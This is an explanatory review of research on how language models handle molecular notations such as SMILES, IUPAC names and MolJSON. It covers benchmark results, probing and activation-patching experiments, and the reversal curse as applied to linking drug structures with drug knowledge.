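The MolJSON score shows that GPT-5 can nearly always find the path once it has the graph, so most of the extra mistakes with the other two notations are probably reading errors. With names, the extra mistakes are almost entirely on molecules with fused rings. On the other molecules, GPT-5 did slightly better with names than with SMILES. A single average for each notation would hide this difference between molecules.

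Weaker models had much more trouble reading. GPT-5-mini scored 53.3% with SMILES, 63.4% with names and 86.6% with MolJSON. It could search a graph to some extent, but often failed to extract one from a SMILES string.

### Building a molecule to order

In the generation task, the model has to produce a molecule with one fluorine, one chlorine and one bromine at set distances from each other. Most prompts also specify the number and size of the rings and how they join. Any molecule that meets the requirements counts as correct. The researchers built each set of requirements from a real structure, so a solution always exists.

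| Required structure | GPT-5, SMILES | IUPAC name | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rings | 89.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| One ring | 67.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Two separate rings | 64.0% | 70.0% | 96.0% |
| Two fused rings | 41.5% | 56.4% | 91.5% |
| Two rings sharing one atom | 57.0% | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| All | 64.0% | 76.3% | 95.3% |

The requirements are the same in every column, so misreading them can't explain the differences. GPT-5 could clearly design most of these molecules. But it may plan a molecule in the notation it is about to write, and then an awkward notation would also make the planning harder.

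The 30-point gap between names and SMILES for a single ring probably comes from counting. The rings in this group had 3 to 27 atoms. A name gives the size in one word, such as "cyclotetracosane" for 24 carbons, but in SMILES the model has to write the right number of atoms before it closes the ring.

GPT-5 also did better at reading than writing on MolLangBench, a benchmark of recognising, editing and generating molecular structures. It was the best model tested, scoring 86.2% on recognition and 43% on generation, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds*. Generating a whole molecule may be harder than recognising a structure, so these figures are weaker evidence about writing than a comparison of notations on the same task.

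### Why MolJSON's advantage may be overstated

Runcie and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at low reasoning effort and without tools. With more reasoning, GPT-5 might have checked its SMILES strings and corrected some of them. A MolJSON answer is also long, and listing the atoms one at a time may let the model do some of the reasoning that the low effort setting cut.

The models also got more help with MolJSON. The researchers used a mode that forces an answer to fit a template. The MolJSON template specified the lists and the permitted elements and bond types. The SMILES template only required text, so nothing stopped a model from leaving a ring open. GPT-5's answers were invalid more often in SMILES than in the other two notations.

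When writing MOL V2000, an older file format, GPT-5-mini often put one line in the wrong place. When the researchers used a more forgiving program to read its answers, its accuracy at converting MolJSON to this format rose from 22.1% to 41.2%.

The tests left out mirror-image forms, salts and several other complications, and were designed to require little chemistry. They show that GPT-5 can recover a molecule and then fail to express it, but not whether it can predict how that molecule reacts.

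### Nine notations on a wider set of tasks

Raja and colleagues' benchmark, MolRepBench, is broader, with eight tasks. Besides the notations described earlier, it includes isomeric SMILES, which adds marks for mirror-image forms, and DeepSMILES, which drops opening brackets and writes one ring symbol instead of a pair.

For each model and task, the notation with the best average score won. It shared the win with any notation that didn't do reliably worse when the questions were redrawn at random 10,000 times. The table counts wins among the 16 models.

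| Task | Notations with the most wins | Canonical SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| Count atoms | InChI 12, CML and MolJSON 9 each | 0 |
| Find functional groups | CML 9, names and MolJSON 4 each | 3 |
| Estimate preference for oil over water | names 16, isomeric SMILES 10 | 7 |
| Estimate polar surface area | names 9, InChI 8 | 7 |
| Count hydrogen-bond donors | CML 13 | 3 |
| Count hydrogen-bond acceptors | InChI 15, MolJSON 13 | 5 |
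| Match a molecule to a description | names 16, canonical SMILES 13 | 13 |
| Decide whether two molecules are the same | CML 14, MolJSON 13 | 0 |
| Recognise a molecule after a hydrogen has moved | CML 13, MolJSON 12 | 7 |
| Recognise a molecule with a different charge | canonical and isomeric SMILES 12 each | 12 |
| Write a molecule from a description | canonical SMILES and names 9 each | 9 |

CML had the most wins, with 81, followed by MolJSON with 75, InChI with 72 and canonical SMILES with 66. Raja and colleagues give CML's total as 81 out of 128, which is 16 models times eight tasks. But they score the four property estimates separately, so there are eleven contests per model and 176 in all. CML therefore won or tied for first in 46% of the contests, rather than 63%. The nine notations had 502 wins in total, so on average nearly three notations tied for first in each contest. Some of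 those ties may reflect small tests, since the matching task had only 78 questions.

The task of deciding whether two molecules are the same also deserves little weight. Random guessing would score 50% on these yes-or-no questions, but most models scored about 25% with six of the nine notations. GPT-5.4 Mini, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 25.0% with canonical SMILES and only 44.0% with CML. Scores so consistently below chance suggest a problem with the pairs or the answer key. Without this task, InChI leads with 71 wins, and CML, canonical SMILES, names, isomeric SMILES and MolJSON each have 62 to 67.

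A similar doubt applies to the question on charges, where most models did no better with IUPAC names than by guessing. Raja and colleagues attribute this to names being neutral by definition, but names can express charge, as "boranuide" does for borohydride. The fault may lie in how the team converted charged molecules to names.

The variation between tasks remains. Models tend to do well with a notation when it displays the fact being asked for, as CML does with hydrogen counts.

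### Two different results on writing

MolJSON was the best output notation in the GPT-5 tests, but GPT-5.4 Mini did better with SMILES when it wrote molecules from descriptions. It produced the right molecule 30.4% of the time with canonical SMILES, 26.0% with names and 20.4% with MolJSON.

Much of the difference comes from answers that weren't valid molecules. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a valid SMILES string 91.6% of the time, but a valid name only 34.8% of the time and valid MolJSON 41.6%. Among the valid answers, 33% of the SMILES strings, 75% of the names and 49% of the MolJSON answers were right. The valid answers in each notation may be for different molecules, so these percentages don't give a fair ranking. Still, they suggest that SMILES led because the model reliably wrote valid strings, rather than because it identified more of the molecules.

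The instructions may also have hurt the longer notations by telling models to keep their reasoning short, because output tokens were limited. Names had a separate advantage because the descriptions often contain fragments of the systematic name that a model can copy. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered correctly 29.2% of the time in names and 5.2% of the time in canonical SMILES.

Raja and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash classify the errors in the answers to ten of the descriptions. In CML, DeepSMILES and SELFIES, most were syntax errors. In canonical SMILES, the answers usually followed the notation's rules but often had the wrong central structure. Ten descriptions are too few to rank the notations, but the SMILES errors show that a model can write a well-formed string without having worked out the molecule.

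### Changing the wording of the question

Notation comparisons usually rely on one wording of each question. Inae and colleagues tested how much the wording matters in ChemDIRT, a benchmark they ran on 23 models. In one test, they kept the molecules in SMILES and asked in four ways whether a compound had proved toxic in clinical trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points between wordings. Llama 3 averaged 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points.

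These swings probably reflect how readily a model answers yes more than how well it understands chemistry. Roughly nine in ten of the compounds weren't toxic. With every wording, the model ChemLLM scored exactly 90.5% and Galactica exactly 9.5%, which is what they would get by giving the same answer every time. On yes-or-no questions, a change of notation could also shift how often a model answers yes without changing how well it reads the molecule.

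Translation was much less sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Luna turned names into correct SMILES strings 15.8% of the time and strings into correct names 9.0% of the time, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.0 points. Rephrasing the request is therefore unlikely to fix the errors in reading and writing.

### What happens inside the model

Raja and colleagues also examined the internals of Qwen3-4B. Its tokeniser turns a typical molecule into 28 tokens in canonical SMILES, 47 as an IUPAC name and 101 in SELFIES. InChI, MolJSON and CML are longer still. Shorter reasoning offset some of this extra length when the model counted atoms from CML or MolJSON. GPT-5 likewise needed little more than half as many tokens to find paths in MolJSON as in SMILES.

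Qwen3-4B processes its input in 36 steps, or layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can extract a property from those numbers:

```
predicted property = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b
```

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the model's numbers. The researchers fit the weights w₁, w₂ and the constant b to molecules whose properties they know, without changing the model. If the predictions are good, the numbers contain information about the property in an accessible form.

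The researchers probed the 24th layer for molecular weight, solubility in oil relative to water, and polar surface area, using 1,000 molecules. The probes worked best with MolJSON, well with the SMILES variants, and worse with CML. But when the researchers asked the model directly for the last two properties, its answers followed the true values more closely than the probes' predictions did.

A poor probe result doesn't show that a model lacks the information. The model may store it in a more complicated form, or gather it only when answering. The second possibility fits the finding that, while preparing its answer, the model drew on the molecule's tokens five to ten times as strongly with CML and MolJSON as with canonical SMILES. Even a good probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information, and it may reflect a simpler cue. For instance, molecular weight is partly predictable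 from the length of the string.

### Specialised models and their originals

Three of the 16 models had extra training in chemistry, and Raja and colleagues tested them alongside the general models they came from. Two of the three, ChemDFM-v2.0 and ChemDFM-R, started as Qwen2.5-14B.

| Task and notation | Qwen2.5-14B | ChemDFM-v2.0 | ChemDFM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a description, canonical SMILES | 16.7% | 66.7% | 60.3% |
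| Recognise a different charge, canonical SMILES | 22.9% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Write from a description, canonical SMILES | 0% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| Write from a description, IUPAC name | 11.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Count atoms, canonical SMILES | 19.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| Count atoms, InChI | 89.5% | 27.5% | 90.5% |

The extra training helped most with SMILES. It made both models worse at writing names, and neither produced any valid molecules in CML or InChI. ChemDFM-v2.0 lost most of its ability to count atoms from InChI, although this only requires finding the number in the formula. A benchmark that used only SMILES would miss these losses.

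Guessing would score 25% on the matching task, which has four options, and 50% on the yes-or-no question about charges. Qwen2.5-14B scored below chance on both, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The specialised models' gains on these tasks may therefore exaggerate their improvement in chemistry, since part of what they learned may have been how to answer in the required form.

The third model, ether0, did worse on nearly every task than Mistral Small 24B, the general model it was built on. It counted atoms correctly for 19.5% of canonical SMILES strings, compared with 36.0% for Mistral.

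### Does familiarity explain the differences?

Models read and wrote molecules better in MolJSON than in SMILES, even though MolJSON's designers published it in 2026, after the release of the models they tested. This seems to contradict the idea that models do best with the notations they saw most often in training. Raja and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by how well they can work out implicit structure, not by familiarity with a notation.

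But MolJSON is a new arrangement of familiar parts. JSON is a standard format for exchanging data on the web, and programmers commonly use lists of points and connections. Chemists had already used JSON for molecules. Open Babel's *JSON Formats*, a manual page for a program that converts chemical files, lists formats from PubChem and from the drawing software ChemDoodle. MolJSON's success shows that a model can use a notation it has never seen, but it doesn't show that familiarity is unimportant.

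MOL V2000 complicates both explanations. Chemists have used this format for decades, and it lists every atom and bond. Yet GPT-5-mini correctly converted it to SMILES only 15.0% of the time, less often than from names or MolJSON. One likely reason is that the file identifies atoms by their order. To find atom 14, a reader has to count down to the fourteenth atom line, past columns of coordinates and zeros. MolJSON gives each atom its own label, so an explicit list may help only when its entries are easy to find.

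Baker and colleagues looked at familiarity more directly by counting how often each notation's name appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text with about three trillion tokens. IUPAC accounted for 43% of the mentions, SMILES for 38%, InChI for 17%, SELFIES for 2% and DeepSMILES for less than 0.1%. This fits the poor results with the last two, but InChI did better than SMILES in their tests despite having fewer than half as many mentions. The count is only a rough guide to familiarity, since a document can contain thousands of SMILES strings without using the word "SMILES".

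Unfamiliar notation can cause errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one DeepSMILES string for a corrupted or mistyped formula and responded that it couldn't determine the structure. When the researchers added five solved examples in the same notation, results with DeepSMILES and SELFIES rose to about the level of those with SMILES. GPT-4o's typical error in predicting how strongly a compound interacts with water fell from 12.24 to 1.57 kilocalories per mole with SELFIES, and from 3.82 to 1.58 with SMILES. However, the examples gave measured values for compounds similar to the one in the question, so the model could have based its answer on those values without learning to read SELFIES.

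A cleaner test would keep MolJSON's lists but replace words such as "atoms" and "bonds" with meaningless ones. If accuracy stayed high, the explicit structure would be the main reason for it. *LAUGHS*, by Nam, Sun and Jung, takes the opposite approach and makes its notation resemble ordinary language, with named groups that closely match the pieces tokenisers cut text into.

### Predicting measured properties

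In their main experiment, Baker and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to predict five laboratory properties, a task that does not require them to write molecules. Most of the models did better with InChI or names than with SMILES. Llama 3.1 405B's typical error in predicting solubility in water, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.34 with SMILES, 1.15 with InChI and 0.93 with names.

The researchers then pooled the results for all models and properties. Their test gives 0 when one notation beats another across the whole range of scores, and they counted anything below 0.2 as significant. Against SMILES, the test gave 0.06 for names and 0.17 for InChI. With five solved examples in the prompt, the result for names was still significant at 0.16, but the result for InChI, at 0.36, was not.

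Some individual results are less secure. In the dataset on compounds that block β-secretase, a neural network generated half of the names and may have made mistakes. In the toxicity test, three of the four models did best with DeepSMILES when they had examples. Baker and colleagues suspect that the models mistook the strings for errors and answered "no", which was usually correct because only 13 of the 143 compounds were toxic. But their score weights the toxic and non-toxic groups equally, so a model that always answers "no" gets only 50. With so few toxic compounds, each one is worth almost four points, so chance is a more likely explanation.

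If names helped only because they are easier to read, a model should predict properties better for the molecules whose atoms it counts correctly. Baker and colleagues found a clear link for only one of the five properties, the interaction with water. Counting atoms is a crude measure of reading, but the result leaves open the possibility that names also give a model better access to what it has learned about a compound.

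## Facts a model holds but does not retrieve from a structure string

Aspirin's SMILES string does not show that people take it for pain. Even a model that recovers every atom and bond from the string must retrieve that fact from memory, and its training text will mostly have mentioned pain near the word "aspirin". It is an access failure if the model states the fact when given the name but not when given the string.

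In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) looked for such failures in seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their benchmark, ChemIDBench, has 896 approved drugs from ChEMBL, a database of drugs and similar compounds. For each drug, they asked the same questions using its trivial name, IUPAC name and canonical SMILES, and told the models to answer without explaining.

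An answer about a drug's use counts as correct if it contains one of the conditions that ChEMBL lists for the drug. Saadi and Wang removed any condition listed for more than 2% of the candidate drugs so that very general answers would not count. A model that recognized a penicillin-like ring and answered "bacterial infections" might therefore get no credit, even though it had inferred something true from the structure.

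### A split in both directions

| Model | Use: trivial name | Use: IUPAC name | Use: SMILES | Benzene ring: trivial name | Benzene ring: IUPAC name | Benzene ring: SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0 | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 57.9% | 60.8% | 80.1% |
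| Qwen2-72B | 43.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 71.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6% | 6.6% | 0.9% | 67.7% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 65.5% | 90.5% | 90.4% |

On the same drugs, all seven models were less accurate about therapeutic use and more accurate about benzene rings when given SMILES strings instead of names. ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the right use for 333 drugs only when it had the name, and for 4 only when it had the string. For benzene rings, it was right about 198 drugs only with the string and 37 only with the name. Saadi and Wang call this a double dissociation. A general weakness with SMILES would lower accuracy on both questions, so it could explain the 2.1% but not the 94.6%.

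IUPAC names consist largely of words and word fragments, yet the models did almost as badly with them as with SMILES when asked about a drug's use. So the gap is between the one name that appears in ordinary writing about a drug and the two notations that describe its structure, rather than between words and symbols.

The split does not yet show that anything is wrong with how the models store knowledge. A pharmacist who knows what hundreds of drugs do, but seldom looks at their structures, would produce the same pattern. Aspirin's string shows the ring as `c1ccccc1`, whereas someone given only the name has to remember the structure.

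Results on the other structural questions were less consistent. Five of the seven models were best at giving a drug's molecular formula from its trivial name, even though the formula can be worked out from the structure string. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 12.7% with names and 1.1% with SMILES. These models probably also learned the formula alongside the name. ChemDFM-v2.0 counted rings correctly for only 7.7% of the SMILES strings, although always giving the most common number would have scored 23.9%. A model can therefore be good at spotting a benzene ring without having read the whole structure, and reading errors may explain some of the failures to retrieve facts from a string.

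### Does the model know which drug it has?

When Saadi and Wang asked for a drug's common name from its SMILES string alone, the models got between 0.1% and 8.0% right. The simplest explanation for the missing facts is that the models didn't recognize the drugs. To test this, the researchers looked separately at the drugs each model could name. The table gives their percentages as numbers of drugs for the six models they report.

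| Model | Drugs named from SMILES | Of these, use correct from SMILES | Use correct from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0 | 62 | 2 | 25 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5 | 72 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For at least 23 drugs, ChemDFM-v2.0 could give the name from the structure string and the use from the name, but not the use from the string. ChemDFM-v1.5 failed in the same way on at least 8 drugs. Saadi and Wang call this a cross-identifier binding failure. The four general models account for only 15 drugs between them, so most of the evidence comes from two related chemistry models.

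ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the correct use of 333 drugs from their names but not from their structure strings. It could name at most about 25 of these drugs from the string, so more than nine-tenths of its access failures involved drugs it had not identified. Saadi and Wang place the core failure in the link between a notation and the model's knowledge, which fairly describes the failures with both identified and unidentified drugs. But failing to recognize a drug is much less surprising than recognizing it and failing to give its use.

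An easier recognition test produced larger groups of recognized drugs. For each drug, the model received a SMILES string and chose between the right name and a wrong one. To pass, it had to choose correctly against each of three wrong names: one from a similar molecule, one picked at random and one from a molecule of very different size. ChemDFM-v2.0 passed for 576 drugs. It gave the right use for 42.7% of these when given the name and 4.0% when given the string.

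Guessing would pass one drug in eight, or about 112 of the 896, and Qwen2.5-7B passed only 240. Drug names also contain clues, so a model could match "chloroquine" to a string containing `Cl` without any information about the drug. Passing the test shows that the model can connect the string and the name to some extent, but not that it would produce the name unprompted.

### Supplying the right name and the wrong one

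Saadi and Wang then gave the models both notations, in the form "the molecule with SMILES …, which is known as …", and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

```
recovery = (accuracy with both − accuracy with SMILES)
           / (accuracy with name − accuracy with SMILES)
```

ChemDFM-v2.0 rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, compared with 38.6% for the name alone, a recovery of about 94%. Recovery ranged from 91.8% to 99.4% across six models and was nearly as high when the questions also covered a drug's molecular target, mechanism of action and therapeutic class.

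This confirms that the model holds the facts and that a long string in the prompt does little to stop it from recalling them. It is weak evidence about whether the model can connect the string to the name, because the model could ignore the string and answer from the name. The opposite test, on Qwen2-72B, showed the same pattern. Adding the string to the name raised the model's accuracy at counting nitrogens from 39.6% to 62.3%, about what it scored with the string alone.

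Another experiment shows that the models largely use each notation separately. Saadi and Wang paired the SMILES string of one drug with the name of another. When asked what the drug was used for, ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the named drug's use 32.3% of the time, not far below its usual score, but it answered questions about benzene rings from the string with 95.3% accuracy.

A person might also trust a label in the question, so it matters whether the models could detect the error when asked directly. ChemDFM-v2.0 rejected 84.3% of wrong names when the two molecules differed greatly in size, but only 36.9% when they were similar. It accepted 93.6% of correct names. ChemDFM-v1.5 rejected more of the wrong names for similar molecules, 43.1%, but it also rejected 34.5% of correct names, so it could hardly distinguish the two.

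### Transplanting an internal state

To find out where the two notations diverge inside a model, Saadi and Wang used activation patching. The method copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. For aspirin, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a sentence about aspirin by name that ends "is primarily used to treat". At one layer, record the vector for the last token of the prompt.
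2. Run the model on the same sentence with the SMILES string in place of the name.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the vector for the last token with the recorded one. Leave all the other tokens alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure the probability that the model gives to the correct condition.
5. Repeat this at other layers, and also with a vector from a different drug as a control.

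The researchers scored the change with logarithms of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. Suppose the score is −1.0 with the name, −3.0 with the string and −1.4 after patching:

```
recovery = (patched − SMILES) / (name − SMILES)
         = (−1.4 + 3.0) / (−1.0 + 3.0)
         = 80%
```

At the best layer, average recovery ranged from 76.4% to 138.4% across models. Averaging may partly explain the values above 100%, because Saadi and Wang included drugs with a gap as small as 0.2, and a gain of 0.6 on such a drug counts as 300%. Vectors from drugs with a different use made the correct answer less likely than it was with the string alone.

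The researchers conclude that the drug's name produces an internal state that supports retrieval, and that the SMILES string does not. But the patched vector could carry either the drug's identity or the finished answer. If it carries "this is aspirin", the later layers look up the use, and the SMILES run was missing only the identity. If it carries "pain", the model had already looked up the use in the run with the name, and the patch transferred the result.

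Earlier work makes the second possibility plausible. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Early layers gather many facts about the subject at the last token of its name. In later layers, the final token of the sentence extracts the one needed to complete it. When the researchers blocked this transfer in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

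Saadi and Wang's patches replaced the vector at the final token and worked best between 50% and 83% of the way through the models, roughly where Geva and colleagues found the transfer. By then, the vector may already have contained the answer. The control doesn't rule this out, because the other drug differed in both identity and use.

A drug with the same use would be a better control. If its vector worked as well as aspirin's, the patch would be transferring the answer rather than the drug's identity. Alternatively, the researchers could take the vector from a sentence about aspirin's molecular target. If that vector still made "pain" more likely, this would suggest that it carried aspirin's identity.

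Saadi and Wang repeated the experiments with proteins, and the results are ambiguous in the same way. They compared the symbol of a protein's gene with the protein's accession number, an arbitrary database code such as P04637. None of the five models could give the gene symbol for any protein from its code, but adding the symbol restored nearly all the lost answers in the four models that knew the symbols well. Patching worked best 78 to 98% of the way through the model, close to the output, and Saadi and Wang treat the patching result only as evidence that the copied state is enough to improve the answer. Nobody can work out a protein from its accession number, so the simplest explanation is that the models never memorized the codes. Something similar may be true of many SMILES strings.

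### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has often seen a drug's name and structure string together may still be unable to name the drug from the string. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When asked for the description from the name, it was right 0.1% of the time, and the correct answer was no more probable than a random one.

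The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given her name. Models can reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in how they retrieve what they learned in training, not in their ability to apply logic.

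*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of a relation and its inverse, which makes it easy to apply to chemistry. The inverse of "has the SMILES string" is "is the SMILES string of". Text about drugs probably usually gives the name before the string, so a model could learn to write aspirin's string from its name without learning to identify aspirin from the string.

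Saadi and Wang did not ask models to write SMILES strings from common names, so their data can't test this. The newer models in *ChemInsight* wrote correct SMILES from common names far more often than Saadi and Wang's models named drugs from SMILES, but the models and compounds differed.

Researchers have since explained the reversal curse in simple cases and found ways to reduce it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward statements alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the model does not favor the right answer over any other. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved the models' answers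 to reversed questions.

A model that has overcome the reversal curse may still store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of a statement as well as to predict the next word. One model, Gemma 3 4B, improved from near zero to 45% accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities. When training never required the models to predict the first item in a statement, accuracy on reversed questions fell back to zero. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as different as those of two separate facts, which suggests that training had added the reverse as a second entry. By analogy, training a model to write structure strings from names might do little to help it name structures from their strings.

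### Joining two facts without writing them down

The reversal curse could explain why models so rarely name a drug from its string, but not why ChemDFM-v2.0 gave wrong answers about drugs it could name. For those drugs, the model had to go from the string to the name and then from the name to the use, without writing down the name in between.

Models of this size are bad at such steps in any subject. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact and could usually combine the facts if they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. Saadi and Wang also tested two of the four models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

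The models did succeed when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and often when one fact was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge from their original training. Balesni and colleagues warn that the artificial set-up of such experiments can cause failures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model answered direct questions about birth years correctly at least 99.1% of the time, but only those with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% when the question took two steps. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

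The binding failure resembles a known limit on what a small model can do before it writes its first word, so it may not be specific to molecules or SMILES. One way to check would be to let the model name the drug before answering. Saadi and Wang tried this, but ChemDFM-v2.0 named only 7.1% of the drugs correctly with the new prompt, and its accuracy on therapeutic use was 4.9%. They don't report accuracy separately for the drugs it named correctly, which is where written steps should help.

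Newer models are also better at combining facts without written reasoning. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, models answered two-step questions this way, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro did best when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave it more tokens to process before answering. Saadi and Wang tested no frontier model, and their general models date from 2024. A current model may be able to name far more drugs from their strings and use the names without writing them down.

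### Editing a fact and training in the missing link

If a model stored each fact about a drug in one place and reached it from every notation, changing the fact using the drug's name should also change the model's answer when it is given the structure string. Saadi and Wang tested this by editing false facts into four models, such as that a drug treats an unrelated condition. One of their two methods, ROME, calculates a targeted change to the weights of a single layer, and the other briefly trains that layer on the new statement.

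An edit can also spill over, so that the model starts to give the new condition for other drugs. The researchers therefore subtracted this leakage:

```
specific transfer = new answer from the drug's SMILES − new answer for unrelated drugs
```

With ROME, ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the false use 52.2% of the time when given the drug's name and 22.1% when given its structure string. But it also gave the false use for 19.8% of unrelated drugs, which leaves a specific transfer of only 2.3 points. Six of the eight combinations of model and method showed no reliable transfer. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B with ROME, at 13.0 points.

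That exception is odd, because Llama 3.1 8B could name fewer than 1% of the drugs from their strings. The leakage measure may be flawed. Saadi and Wang asked about the unrelated drugs by name, and a model may resist a false answer better when it can recall what the named drug does than when it reads an unfamiliar string. Asking about the unrelated drugs by their strings would be a fairer comparison. The six failures are to be expected from models that can seldom identify the drug a string represents.

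Saadi and Wang's remedy trains the model to connect a structure string with facts it already holds about the drug. In their method, Binding Self-Distillation, a frozen copy of the model reads the string, the drug's name and the start of a statement, such as "is known for". A second copy reads the same text without the name. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the second copy's next-token predictions resemble those of the first. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Yan and colleagues used to penalise disagreement between notations. The training data include no correct answers about the drug.

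The researchers trained a separate adapter for each drug, choosing only drugs whose use the model already knew from the name. They then tested the model on up to four facts per drug, giving it only the SMILES string.

| Model | Drugs | Facts per drug, before and after | Therapeutic use, before and after | Molecular target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0 | 389 | 0.05 → 0.87 | 2.1% → 51.4% | 0.0% → 27.6% |
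| ChemDFM-v1.5 | 47 | 0.51 → 0.85 | 25.5% → 42.6% | 5.1% → 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 390 | 0.06 → 0.73 | 4.1% → 13.6% | 1.4% → 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 351 | 0.04 → 0.85 | 1.1% → 36.2% | 0.4% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 378 | 0.02 → 0.78 | 0.3% → 42.3% | 0.7% → 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 389 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.3% → 38.8% | 0.7% → 19.9% |

Qwen2-72B improved from 0.01 to 0.85 facts per drug. Gains this large are good evidence that the models already had the facts. The gains varied by type of fact, however, and ChemDFM-v1.5 got worse at giving mechanisms of action, falling from 17.1% to 12.2%.

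The method is hard to use in practice because someone has to know a drug's name to train its adapter, and has to recognize the drug again to load the right one. Putting the name in the prompt would be easier and also works better. ChemDFM-v2.0 then gives 1.01 facts per drug instead of 0.87.

An adapter for one drug might also push the model towards giving that drug's facts for any input string. Saadi and Wang guarded against this by training each adapter to leave the predictions for eight other drugs unchanged. With ChemDFM-v2.0, accuracy on facts about neighbouring molecules stayed at about 76%.

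They leave open whether the remedy can extend to drugs outside the training data. An experiment on invented people suggests this will be difficult. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on facts about 100,000 people. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The best mixture of training texts raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to 76%. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2%, although the models knew most of the single facts.

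Drugs pose a further difficulty because no rule derives a compound's trivial name from its structure. A model has to memorize which name goes with each structure, as people do.

### What a model encodes from the strings themselves

Saadi and Wang also compared the models' internal vectors for the different notations. The SMILES vector nearest to a drug's trivial-name vector, out of 896, belonged to the same drug at most 2.8% of the time. For IUPAC names, the match rate was 13.5% in ChemDFM-v2.0 and 15.0% in ChemDFM-v1.5, compared with 2.6% and 3.9% in the general models they came from. The extra training had brought the two structural notations closer together but had done little for the trivial names. However, the vectors are averages over the whole prompt, so they partly reflect its wording.

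A model trained only on SMILES shows more clearly what the strings alone can teach. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, MolFormer, which learned by filling in hidden pieces of canonical strings and so has no drug names or medical facts to retrieve.

Each of its layers describes a token with 768 numbers, and a single number can represent many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the 768 numbers into 3,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once. Such features are often easier to interpret. They then compared where each feature was active with a library of chemical patterns.

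Many features in the early layers corresponded to single atoms, while more of those in the later layers corresponded to an atom in particular surroundings. Carboxylic acids, like the one in aspirin, and amides, like the one in nicotinamide, seem to share a feature for the carbon–oxygen double bond. A second feature marks the single bond to oxygen or nitrogen that distinguishes the two groups. The standard for a match was fairly lenient. A feature passed if it was active at at least half of the places where a pattern occurred and at least half of its activity was at those places.

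Other features tracked position in the string. One was stronger on carbons outside aromatic rings later in the string, and another followed double-bonded oxygens. These position features were most common in the early layers, and they changed the most when the researchers rewrote a string in another order. The changes seemed to spread to later layers, which would be one way for reordering a string to alter a model's answer.

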